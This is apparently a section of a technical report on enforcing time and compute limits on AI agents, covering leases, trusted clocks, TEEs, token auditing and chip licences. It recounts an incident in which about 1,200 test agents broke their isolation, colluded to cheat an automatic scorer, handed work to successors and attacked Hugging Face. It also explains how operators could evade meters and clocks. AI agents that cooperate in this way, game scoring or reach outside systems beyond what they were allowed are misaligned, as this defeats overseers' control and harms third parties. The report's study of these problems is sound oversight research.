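A ledger on another machine also needs a way to stop a worker. It could send the worker's supervisor a message to end the run, but the message might never arrive. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that lapses at a set time unless renewed. The supervisor ends the run when the lease lapses, even if it receives no message. To enforce a two-hour limit, the ledger could issue 24 five-minute leases, one after another, and then refuse the next.

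Commercial platforms already have timers of this kind. An E2B sandbox times out after five minutes by default unless the customer resets the timer, and AWS shuts down an idle session after 15 minutes unless a new request arrives. The customer can renew either lease repeatedly. A lease limits the work only if the party that renews it also keeps a running total across renewals.

The supervisor measures the lease on its own clock, and a slow clock makes the lease longer. Let D be the intended length, ρ the fraction by which the clock runs slow, and m the time the permission takes to arrive. The worker then stops at most

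D / (1 − ρ) + m

after the ledger grants the lease. If the clock loses one second in every 10,000, a five-minute lease lasts an extra 0.03 seconds, which hardly matters. The delay m can be much longer, but the supervisor can remove it by counting from the moment it asked for the lease instead of the moment the reply arrived.

Leases that expire at a stated time of day are more fragile. If the ledger grants permission until 14:05 and the supervisor's clock is two minutes behind, a five-minute lease lasts seven minutes. A clock that is two minutes ahead cuts the lease to three minutes and may stop legitimate work. The ledger can grant slightly shorter leases to allow for clock errors of a known size, but this doesn't protect against a clock that somebody has deliberately slowed, which the next section covers.

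The longer the lease, the more work can continue after the ledger marks it to be stopped. With five-minute leases, 20 workers at 60 tokens a second can generate up to 360,000 more tokens. With one-minute leases, the maximum is 72,000, but a network fault lasting just over a minute is enough to stop every worker.

### When the network fails

If a worker loses contact with the ledger, its supervisor has to either stop it or let it continue without permission. Suppose 20 workers have used 900,000 of their 1,000,000 tokens when the connection fails for 30 minutes. No calls are in progress, and each worker would generate 60 tokens a second for the whole outage if it were not stopped.

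| Rule during the failure | Highest total | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 3,060,000 | None |
| Stop at once | 900,000 | 10 agent-hours |
| Use only tokens allotted in advance (5,000 each) | 1,000,000 | About 9.5 agent-hours |

Better software cannot remove this choice. Suppose the failure splits the workers into two groups that can't reach each other or the ledger, with 100,000 tokens left. If each group may spend all 100,000, together they can exceed the limit by 100,000. The limit holds only if both groups stop or if the ledger had already divided the tokens between them. Dividing tokens in advance lets some work continue, but one worker can run out while another has tokens it doesn't use.

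The right choice depends on the limit's purpose. If a company mainly wants a predictable bill, an occasional overrun may cost less than ten lost agent-hours. A limit meant to contain an agent should stop the work, because otherwise the agent could escape the limit by breaking the connection. If some work cannot safely stop, the operator needs to keep a reserve for it on the same side of the network as the worker.

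### The Hugging Face incident

A ledger counts what agents consume, but information can also pass between runs, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had a budget, but the budgets varied, and some allowed an agent to run for many days.

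OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they cooperated mainly to find ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

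The shared messages outlasted the runs in which they were written. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then coordinated the work of hundreds of agents. When a technical reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, the agent's messages remained on the board. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

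They read only a small part of the material themselves and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI also withheld the budget sizes, so outsiders can't calculate how many agent-hours the incident involved.

A strict two-hour limit on each run would have made the incident harder to carry out, because two of the agents could not have done what they did in a single two-hour run. The agent that started the main board posted its first message seven hours after discovering that it could leave entries there, and it was still running ten hours later. Another agent found working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and a first way into its systems 19 hours later.

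The attack also provides some evidence of what happens when many runs end together. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why they stopped, although the investigators think that some outside process ended the runs before their budgets ran out. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, so the agents may have been putting less effort into it anyway. The remaining agents kept going until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

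Agents could still have built on each other's work under a two-hour limit. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so a short run leaves enough time to read what others have found and add to it. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July when it replaced the system that held it, but agents launched from the evening of 7 July had a new one within about a day. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the main board and adopted methods the first set had left there.

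Individual budgets may even have encouraged some of the risky behaviour. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. An agent near the end of its budget had less to lose, and the group kept whatever it learned. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended.

A ledger tied to the task would have counted the first agent and its successor as one piece of work, so the handover would not have increased the budget. It would have done less to limit the incident as a whole, because OpenAI had authorised tens of thousands of runs, some lasting days, and a total budget large enough for the planned test would also have been enough for the attack. Containing the attack would have required isolating the agents from each other and from outside systems, and clearing any shared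 storage before the next set of runs.

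## Can an outsider trust the clock?

Shared ledgers, leases and two-hour timers all depend on a clock, and that clock usually runs on a machine that the operator owns or rents. If the clock loses ten minutes in every hour, a two-hour limit lasts two hours and 24 minutes, but the run's log still shows two hours. As with leases, a slow clock lets the agent overrun, which helps an operator who wants extra time, while a fast clock ends honest work early, which would suit somebody trying to disrupt the operator's work.

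### Where a cloud machine gets its time

A quartz crystal in a computer vibrates at a nearly constant rate, and a counter in the processor counts the cycles from the moment the machine powers on. The operating system divides the count by the crystal's frequency to get seconds, and it fetches the date and corrections from a server on the network. The corrections are needed because a crystal's rate changes with temperature. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, estimates that without corrections a machine with a cheap crystal may drift by several minutes a day, and one with a temperature-controlled crystal by a few seconds.

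A cloud machine has another layer, the hypervisor, which is software that lets several virtual machines share one physical machine. It gives each virtual machine its own virtual counter and timers.

| Source of time | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Crystal and hardware counter | Whoever has physical access, normally the cloud company |
| Counter that the virtual machine reads | Whoever runs the hypervisor, normally the cloud company |
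| Operating system's clock | Anyone with administrator rights in the virtual machine, normally the operator |
| Network time | The owner of the time server, and anyone on the route who can delay messages |

An operator who owns the machines controls the first three rows and part of the fourth. Software flaws can also give control to someone else. Nasrullah and Anwar count 1,198 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical. The count includes flaws of every kind, but anyone who uses one to take over a machine can also change its clock.

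Some changes to a clock don't affect a time limit. Nasrullah and Anwar list four properties of an ideal clock: it always moves forward, it keeps a constant rate, its rate matches that of a reference clock, and it counts from the same starting date as the reference. A two-hour limit measured on a monotonic clock depends on the clock's rate but not on its starting date. A limit that ends at a stated time of day needs all four properties.

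### What authenticated network time leaves open

Most computers on the internet correct their clocks through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Network Time Security (NTS) adds encryption and authentication, so nobody between the two machines can forge or alter a reply. The Roughtime protocol has the server sign the time together with a random number from the client, which prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as new. A client that asks several servers in turn can keep the signed replies as evidence if one gives a false time.

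Neither protocol can prevent a delay. In NTP the client notes when it sends a request (T₁) and when it receives the reply (T₄), and the server notes when it receives the request (T₂) and when it replies (T₃). The client then estimates how far its own clock is behind:

offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

The formula is right only if the request and the reply take equally long. Suppose the client's clock is correct, the request takes 0.05 seconds and the reply takes 2.05 seconds. The formula gives an offset of −1 second, so the client sets its clock back by one second, even though every message was genuine.

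The error can't exceed half the round-trip time, so a client can limit the error by ignoring slow replies. But the client measures that time on its own clock, which may be wrong. Asking several servers makes interference harder unless all the messages pass through the same device, and a virtual machine's messages all pass through its host. Nasrullah and Anwar also cite a proof that a protocol can rule out delays completely only if its messages take the shortest path between the machines, which the internet doesn't guarantee.

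### Pauses inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. If the supervisor runs inside one, the operator can't rewrite its code or its stored deadline. Intel's SGX is a TEE that protects part of a single program, called an enclave, but the operating system outside still decides when the enclave runs.

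*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) explains that when an enclave resumes after an interruption, its code can detect the interruption but can't measure how long it lasted. The code can't rely on the processor's counter, because the host can change it while the enclave is paused. Even on a machine tuned to reduce interruptions, the longest uninterrupted stretch was about 1.58 seconds.

If the host pauses a supervisor for 20 minutes and hides the gap, an agent on another machine can work 20 minutes past its limit. An agent in the same enclave as the supervisor stops too, so its working time is correct and only the wall-clock time is wrong. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a TEE for small connected devices that separately counts all the time since the device last restarted and the time spent running the enclave.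 A limit that has to survive a restart would also need a stored total, because the first count starts again from zero.

An older approach relies on the machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts before the operating system. In *Aurora* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018), the firmware reads the hardware clock and sends the enclave an encrypted answer. This protects the reading from the operating system, but the verifier has to trust the firmware's manufacturer. The design also doesn't deal with a host that blocks the requests.

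### Machines that check each other

Triad uses three enclaves on different machines, each keeping a running timestamp. When the host interrupts an enclave, that enclave treats its timestamp as unreliable and requests the time from another. They query an outside server only if all three have been interrupted at once. In a 500-second test, nearly all readings came from the enclaves' own timestamps, about 1,730 came from other enclaves and one came from outside. Average errors were below half a millisecond and the largest error was 28 milliseconds, which is negligible for a two-hour limit.

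Fernandez and colleagues place Triad at the third of four levels on a scale that Alder and others devised for clocks in TEEs. The first level is a clock that only moves forward. The second is a trusted remote clock whose messages the host can delay, and the third is a local clock that the host can delay only by interrupting the code. The fourth is a clock that nobody can interrupt or delay. A supervisor that has to stop an agent on time needs the fourth level, because a correct reading doesn't help if the code that should act on it is paused.

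Those measurements came from machines that nobody was attacking. Triad's code is not public, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, wrote their own version and tested it with one compromised machine out of three. They found two weaknesses:

- Each machine sets its clock rate by exchanging messages with an outside server over periods of about a second. It can't distinguish a slow message from a difference in clock speed, so its rate can be badly wrong.
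- When a machine asks another for the time, it accepts the answer if it is later than its own timestamp. If the answer is earlier, it keeps its own. The group therefore follows its fastest clock.

In tests by Bettinger and colleagues, the compromised machine's clock could lose 91 milliseconds every second or gain 113. When it ran fast, the honest machines' clocks repeatedly jumped forward to match it, for example by about 35 milliseconds when they first consulted it. Bettinger and colleagues conclude that one compromised machine can push the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead, and that those machines can then pass the error on.

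This spreading error would end honest work early. The honest machines ignored the slow clock, but it is the bigger concern for a verifier, because an operator who wants its agent to run past the limit needs to slow only the clock that times that agent. Answers from the machine's peers kept correcting its slow clock when the host interrupted it often, but the error could keep growing when interruptions were rare.

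*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the system to deal with both weaknesses. Each machine measures its clock rate over a much longer period, such as 100 seconds. An uncertainty of a tenth of a second in a message delay is 10% of a one-second measurement but only 0.1% of a 100-second one. The machines also compare clocks without copying them, and a machine whose clock disagrees with the others stops giving out the time. In the tests, each machine had to repeat this comparison at least about every 1.5 seconds, even if its host never interrupted it.

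Without interference, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within a millisecond of the reference. When one of the three machines was malicious and tried to run slow, its error stayed within 0.13 milliseconds and it could provide timestamps only 60% of the time. A machine that ran fast always lost that ability once its error exceeded the tolerance. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because TriHaRd's own team designed the attacks and tested them with all three clocks on one physical computer.

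TriHaRd also assumes that fewer than half of the hosts are malicious. With n machines, the number that an attacker controls, f, has to satisfy

n ≥ 2f + 1

so three machines can tolerate one attacker and five can tolerate two. An operator who owns all the machines breaks this assumption, however many there are. A verifier would need them to belong to different parties, for example the operator, the cloud company and the verifier itself. TriHaRd expects the machines to be close together, and over longer distances the comparisons would be less precise, but a limit of several hours can tolerate an error of a tenth of a second.

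The supervisor also needs a rule for when it can't get the time. TriHaRd withholds timestamps when a clock looks suspicious, which enforces a limit only if the supervisor then stops the agent.

Another design, T3E, takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers. Bettinger and colleagues note that the chip's owner can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. The table shows how long a nominal two-hour run would last if each of these errors persisted throughout.

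| Clock | Error in rate | True length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| TriHaRd, no interference | 0.3 parts per million | 2 h, within about 2 milliseconds |
| NTP's standard tolerance | 15 parts per million | 2 h, within about 0.1 seconds |
| Triad, no interference | About 110 parts per million | 2 h, within about 0.8 seconds |
| Triad, compromised and slow | 9.1% slow | 2 h 12 min |
| Triad, compromised and fast | 11.3% fast | 1 h 48 min |
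| TPM at its slowest | 32.5% slow | 2 h 58 min |
| TPM at its fastest | 32.5% fast | 1 h 31 min |

Ordinary drift hardly matters at this scale. The compromised Triad figures are examples from one experiment, so they aren't upper limits.

### Protected counters in AMD and Intel processors

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Both now offer a counter that the hypervisor can't change during a run.

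Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, explains how AMD's version works. In simplified form, the counter that a virtual machine reads is

reading = scale × hardware count + offset

On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor sets the scale and offset of the clock reading, so it can slow the reading or stop it. AMD's optional SecureTSC feature keeps both numbers in encrypted memory and uses a hardware count that software can't rewrite. Bettinger and colleagues report that with Intel TDX, if the hypervisor shifts the counter while the virtual machine is paused, the processor detects the shift and reports an error when the machine resumes.

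The hardware count should solve much of the problem with hidden pauses. It continues while a virtual machine is paused, so a supervisor can record afterwards how much time it missed. The supervisor still can't act during the pause, so an agent on another machine could overrun its limit until the supervisor resumes.

The host chooses the counter's frequency before an AMD virtual machine starts, as Juffinger, Neela and Gruss note in *Not So Secure TSC*. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, offers this as a setting. The choice is harmless as long as the supervisor uses the right frequency to convert cycles into time. A count of 7.2 trillion cycles is one hour at 2 gigahertz but 48 minutes at 2.5. The supervisor should therefore get the frequency from AMD's security processor, not the host.

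Even then, the stated frequency may be slightly wrong. *x86/sev* (Dadhania, 2025) describes a Linux fix for a reported frequency that was typically about 0.2% off. Over two hours, that error adds up to about 14 seconds, far more than the drift NTP normally tolerates but a small fraction of the limit.

Software support is recent. Guest support is in Linux 6.14, according to the notes to a later patch set, *Enable Secure TSC for SEV-SNP*. In August 2025 a maintainer told Dadhania that he had accepted host support into the development code of KVM, Linux's hypervisor. Juffinger and colleagues, who reported their findings to AMD in spring 2024, used their own server because public cloud companies were still adopting the feature. A verifier can't assume that a confidential virtual machine has a protected counter just because the processor supports one.

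The protected counter also reveals how long the physical machine has been running. Because few machines in a data centre start at exactly the same moment, Juffinger and colleagues used this to detect whether two virtual machines were on the same physical machine. That could help an attacker spy on another virtual machine through shared hardware. AMD replied that SecureTSC is not meant to address this threat.

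### What attestation says about time

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of which code it is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes SEV-SNP's attestation as a signed measurement of the virtual machine's initial state, which a remote verifier can check against AMD's certificates. The setting that turns on SecureTSC is part of that initial state, so attestation should let a verifier check whether SecureTSC is on.

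A statement about the virtual machine's initial state can show that a supervisor with a limit of 7,200 seconds started up, but not how long the machine ran. To show that, the supervisor has to sign the counter readings at the start and the end. The verifier then relies on the supervisor's code, the counter and the signing key, and also has to know that the agent could not work without the supervisor.

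Likewise, a signature over an AI chip's firmware and settings identifies the chip's state but doesn't measure its working time. To cover time, the chip would have to sign readings from a counter that its owner can't change, and account for any restarts between readings. AMD's and Intel's protected counters are in the main processor, so they provide no evidence that an AI chip in the same machine can do this. The next section covers further problems with metering work inside a TEE.

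### What a verifier's own clock can show

A verifier can avoid the operator's clock altogether by using its own. Suppose it sends the operator a new random number at 12:00:00 and receives a result that depends on the number at 13:00:05. Nobody could have started the dependent work before the number existed, and it must have ended before the result arrived. If s is the time of sending and r the time of receipt, both on the verifier's clock, then

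duration of the dependent work ≤ r − s = 3,605 seconds

This bound doesn't use the operator's clock, so it holds whether that clock is slow or fast. Network delays make the bound longer than the true duration but can't make it false. If the verifier's own clock is wrong by 15 parts per million, the bound is off by about 0.05 seconds.

The bound covers only work that depends on the number. If an agent spent five hours on a report and then copied the number onto the last page, the bound would cover only the copying. The number has to determine what the agent does, for instance by selecting the data it must analyse.

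Even then, the operator may have done the work in advance. Suppose the number selects 100 documents out of a million, and analysing each one takes a second. The operator could analyse all million beforehand and look up the right 100 answers when the number arrives. This would take one machine more than eleven days, but a thousand machines only about 17 minutes. Choosing from a much larger set makes this impractical, but not every useful task allows that.

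The bound also doesn't limit how many machines worked during those 3,605 seconds. It doesn't show that the agent stopped afterwards either, since the operator can send the result at 13:00:05 and leave the agent running all night. The verifier has therefore limited only one chain of work that led to one result, not the whole run.

A verifier can enforce a time limit itself if the agent needs something the verifier controls. For example, if every model request has to pass through the verifier's gateway, the verifier can refuse all requests after two hours on its own clock. This limit is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation. But it covers only requests sent through the gateway, so an operator with another copy of the model could keep running the agent.

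### Proving that enough time has passed

Cryptography can prove the opposite kind of claim, that at least a certain amount of time has passed. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch introduced the verifiable delay function in 2018. It is a calculation that takes a set number of steps in sequence, so more processors hardly speed it up, but anyone can check the result quickly.

One way to build such a function is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N. If N is 77 and the starting number is 3, four steps give

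3 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25

Each step needs the result of the one before. In practice, N has hundreds of digits, and whoever does the calculation must not know its prime factors, because they would provide a shortcut. That person also supplies a short proof, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

If the calculation takes n steps and the fastest available hardware can do v steps a second, then

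time taken ≥ n / v

At a million steps a second, 3.6 billion steps take at least an hour. If someone secretly has hardware twice as fast, the same proof guarantees only 30 minutes. The starting number also has to be new, or the operator could have begun the day before. A verifier can ensure this by choosing the number at random, as in the earlier example.

A proof of this kind can't enforce a two-hour limit. The operator can run the calculation on one machine while the agent runs on another, and a proof that at least an hour passed is consistent with an agent that worked for ten minutes or ten hours. Such a proof is better suited to enforcing a compulsory wait. If the rules require 30 minutes between two stages of a task so that people can review the first, the second stage could require the result of a delay calculation that starts from the first stage's output.

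For a single result, "no longer than this" can be easier to prove than "at least this long". The random-number test gives an upper bound using only the verifier's clock, while the delay function's lower bound depends on an estimate of the fastest hardware anyone has.

For a whole run, a minimum running time is easier to verify than a maximum. To show that a run lasted at least an hour, an operator needs evidence of activity an hour apart, such as two signed messages from the same attested supervisor in reply to the verifier's random numbers. The operator can show that the run lasted no more than an hour only by ruling out work before the first message, after the last one, and on every other machine it could have used. Even a perfectly accurate clock can't rule out work on machines that the verifier doesn't know about.

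## Can an outsider check how much computing was done?

A limit on tokens, processor time or operations needs a meter as well as a clock. Most research on whether to trust such a meter is about billing. Cloud customers pay for what the meter shows, so researchers worry about a provider that reports more than it delivered. An operator under a cap has the opposite incentive. If a run uses an amount m, the operator reports r, and the limit is L, then

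- a padded bill means r > m
- a hidden breach of the limit means r ≤ L < m

An operator whose agent used 1.4 million tokens under a limit of 1 million would appear to comply by reporting 900,000.

Understated compute is also harder to detect than overstated compute. An auditor who suspects overstatement can ask to see the work behind the reported total. If the auditor suspects that some work was left out, checking the reported work doesn't help much, because it only shows that the run used at least that amount.

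If an operator buys tokens from an independent provider, the invoice is fairly good evidence of the most tokens the operator could have used, because the provider wants to charge for every token. This assumes that the two companies aren't cooperating and that the operator has no second provider. If the provider pads the bill, the run reaches its limit too early, which doesn't harm the verifier. There is no such invoice when an operator runs its own model on its own chips.

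### Processor time

Liu and Ding (2010), in *On Trustworthiness of CPU Usage Metering and Accounting*, explain why an operating system's count of processor time can be wrong. As they describe it, Linux checks at fixed intervals of 1 to 10 milliseconds which program is running and attributes the whole interval to that program. If one program runs for the first 9 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond interval and another runs for the last millisecond, the system attributes all 10 to the second program and none to the first. Such errors tend to even out over time unless someone deliberately prevents it.

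The count also starts before the program's own code runs, so it includes the loading of shared software that the provider supplies. Liu and Ding found several ways to inflate the count, even assuming that the provider leaves the core of the operating system and the customer's program intact. They did not study understatement, but when the system charges an interval to the wrong program, that interval is missing from the right program's total. An operator who owns the machine could also alter the operating system.

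A more trustworthy meter has to be somewhere the provider's software can't reach. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system, ALIBI, which places a trusted observer in the hypervisor and runs the provider's software on top of it in a further layer of virtualization. ALIBI uses a TPM, the security chip described earlier, to help establish trust in the observer. But everyone has to trust a lot of code, including the whole Linux kernel.

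Tople and colleagues also object that an outside observer will charge a customer for copies and restarts that the provider started unasked. This is a flaw in a billing system, but it is useful for enforcing a cap, which should count all computing, whether or not the customer requested it. Of the processor meters discussed here, an observer that runs beneath everything else on the machine is the best placed to catch understated computing use.

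Their own system, VeriCount, puts the meter inside the program it measures:

- The client's compiler adds accounting code to the program.
- The provider checks that the program hasn't bypassed or altered this code, and refuses to run it otherwise.
- The program and its meter run together in an SGX enclave, where a software barrier keeps the program away from the meter's data.
- At the end, a trusted analyser compares the log with terms agreed in advance, such as how often the provider may restart the program after a crash.

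VeriCount slowed programs by 3.62% on average compared with running them in an enclave without accounting. It added 542 lines to the code that both sides have to trust, and its readings did not discernibly differ from those of the operating system's own tool.

Tople and colleagues' paper on VeriCount is unusual in considering a client who wants a low reading as well as a provider who wants a high one. It assumes that the two do not collude, because their interests conflict. Under a cap, however, both may want the agent to continue, and a company that runs agents on its own machines is both client and provider. In either case, the outside verifier would have to do the provider's check itself. Even then, VeriCount would not measure a second program running outside the enclave.

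*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) measures computing time inside an enclave, for cloud services that bill for each short function a customer runs. The measurement adds less than 6.3% to the running time. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) counts instructions instead, because the host can delay an enclave's requests for the time. It translates programs into WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, and inserts counters automatically. The counting slows programs by at most 10%. A given calculation produces the same count on a fast machine and a slow one, so the count reflects the amount of work more closely than a time would.

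These systems can separate an agent's local work from everything else on the machine, because each count is tied to a program whose code the verifier can identify. But the processors that Goltzsche and colleagues used had only 93 megabytes of usable enclave memory, and swapping data in and out is slow. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, over a thousand times as much. Such a meter could therefore cover the harness and the agent's tools, but not the model.

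### Tokens

Operators can't count all of a hosted model's tokens themselves, because providers hide much of the text that reasoning models generate. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens to answer a question. The user saw 326 of them, and the other 2,624 were hidden reasoning, billed at the same rate.

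*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a third party audit the hidden tokens without reading most of them. The provider converts each token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that represents the token and the block of text around it. It then hashes each fingerprint, turning it into a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. The provider hashes these codes together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code remains, and gives that code to the auditor.

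The provider can no longer change any fingerprint without changing the final code. To check one token out of 1,024, the auditor asks for its fingerprint and the ten neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, then recalculates the final code. In a second test, the auditor looks for filler by estimating whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were forged.

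CoIn was designed to detect overstated token counts, and its method can't verify that a model stayed under a cap. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens and the provider builds the tree from only 3,000 of them, the fingerprints will still match and the text will still be relevant. The final code commits the provider to the tokens it lists, but the auditor can't detect the 2,000 left out.

PALACE, a system by Wang and colleagues, estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. It uses a small language model trained on examples for which the provider has released the full reasoning. Comparing reports with these estimates could in principle catch understatement as well as overstatement, but the estimates are too rough to catch much understatement. In one test, 63.81% of them were within 33% of the true number. If an auditor accepts any report within 33% of the estimate,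 an operator who used 3,000 tokens could report 2,010 and pass even when the estimate is exactly right. Adding up many answers cancels random errors but not a consistent bias.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested CoIn, PALACE and a third auditor against dishonest providers. They inflated the hidden token count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it, which would turn a bill of $100 into about $1,569. CoIn checked that the text looked like relevant reasoning, but not that the model had generated it for that answer. A provider could tamper with the examples used to train PALACE, which raised its estimates for the affected answers by 247% on average. Presumably a provider could also use bad examples to lower the estimates.

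Hoque and colleagues call the underlying weakness a "proxy gap". The auditor wants to know how many tokens the model generated but can only use the evidence to answer an easier question. The provider also controls that evidence and can often test a report before submitting it.

The third auditor sees all the reasoning and compares the reported token counts with statistical estimates over many requests. A provider could still overstate the total by 50.85%, because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. This auditor is even less suited to checking a cap, because a report that is too low makes the provider look more honest. Hoque and colleagues suggest testing for reports that are too low as well as too high, but this needs careful calibration because the auditor's estimates are usually too high. Even honest reports therefore look too low, by an amount that varies with the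 kind of text.

A verifier who knows the model's vocabulary can calculate the smallest number of tokens that could encode a visible text. A reported token count below that minimum must be false. This check works only on text that the operator hands over.

The strongest remedy Hoque and colleagues discuss is a protected meter, which they did not build. It would count tokens as the provider's system processes them and sign a receipt for each request. The receipts would make it much harder to understate the requests that pass through the meter, but a provider could still answer other requests on a server without a meter.

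An auditor can also rerun some of the work. Servers usually process several conversations together as a batch, so an operator might report some of a batch and hide the rest. Auditors have generally accepted approximate matches because AI chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which leaves room for hidden work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor with the right information can reproduce the results exactly, even on different hardware. The auditor can then use the rounding errors to identify the setup that produced them. This is one of the few methods aimed at unreported work, although the auditor still needs a record of each batch to rerun.

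An outside auditor with a correct token count still can't tell which requests came from one agent. CoIn audits one answer at a time, and PALACE can add up several answers but doesn't establish that they came from the same agent. An agent that makes 400 model calls may look the same as 400 customers who make one each. Someone other than the operator would have to assign an identity to the run, as with the shared ledgers described earlier.

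### AI chips and data centres

A verifier can avoid relying on a list of reported work by starting from what the machines could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The verifier confirms as much of the declared work as possible, for instance by running parts of it again, and calculates

unexplained computing = total capacity − confirmed work

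A data centre with 1,000 chips can supply 24,000 accelerator-hours in a day. If the verifier confirms 21,000, the other 3,000 may have been idle time or hidden work. An operator who understates the work makes this unexplained amount larger, so understating it does not help the operator show that it stayed under a cap.

It is hard to decide how large a gap can be innocent. A training run reported as 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Agents make the problem worse because chips that generate text run far below their peak even when busy. An operator might also explain the gap by claiming implausible work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

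Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the first detailed schemes for checking large training runs. It has three parts:

- The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters).
- The operator keeps enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights.
- Governments monitor the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

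Undeclared training would leave weight snapshots that the operator can't explain, so the scheme does address understated training. But a model's weights normally stay the same while it runs as an agent, so a snapshot would look identical whether the model ran one agent for an hour or a thousand agents for a month.

Licences would limit chips directly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator signs a licence, a small file that allows one named chip a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and the licence's identity number, so nobody can use the same licence twice. It then counts its cycles and halts at the limit. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a two-hour licence would allow 10.8 trillion cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers licences for a set number of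 operations or memory transfers, after which the chip might slow down instead of stopping.

A chip stops when its licence runs out, so an operator gains nothing by underreporting its use to the regulator. This is the closest hardware equivalent of a non-discretionary limit, as long as the operator can't alter the counter or obtain extra licences. However, the limit applies to each chip separately, so a thousand chips with two-hour licences can supply 2,000 accelerator-hours. When a chip's licence runs out, every customer's work on that chip also stops.

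*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, memory accesses and power use. These counters are the cheapest starting point but the weakest against an adversary, because they were made for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Another proposal is to build small security blocks into the chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and would subtract from an allowance with every authorised computation.

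*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks and signs data from the chip. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret signing keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could also enforce rules about what the chip does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both adding such equipment to existing chips and designing it into new ones. A programmable processor of this kind could in theory enforce a limit on one identified run, which a cycle count cannot do.

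### Measuring from outside the chip

A verifier who doesn't trust the chip can measure its electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that tamper-resistant, attested monitoring firmware for AI chips does not yet exist, whereas a meter on the power feed can belong to the verifier. Every operation uses energy, so the energy total might limit how many operations took place. In simplified form,

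power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The problem is that the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The meter can't exclude hidden work of up to

((e_high − e_low) × D + ΔE) / e_hidden

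where D is the number of declared operations, e_high and e_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use, ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead, and e_hidden is the energy per hidden operation. Suppose the operator declares 100 operations that might each use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and the overhead is known exactly. If a hidden operation uses 0.5 units, the operator could hide 0.4 × 100 / 0.5 = 80 of them. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which sometimes sets a lower maximum.

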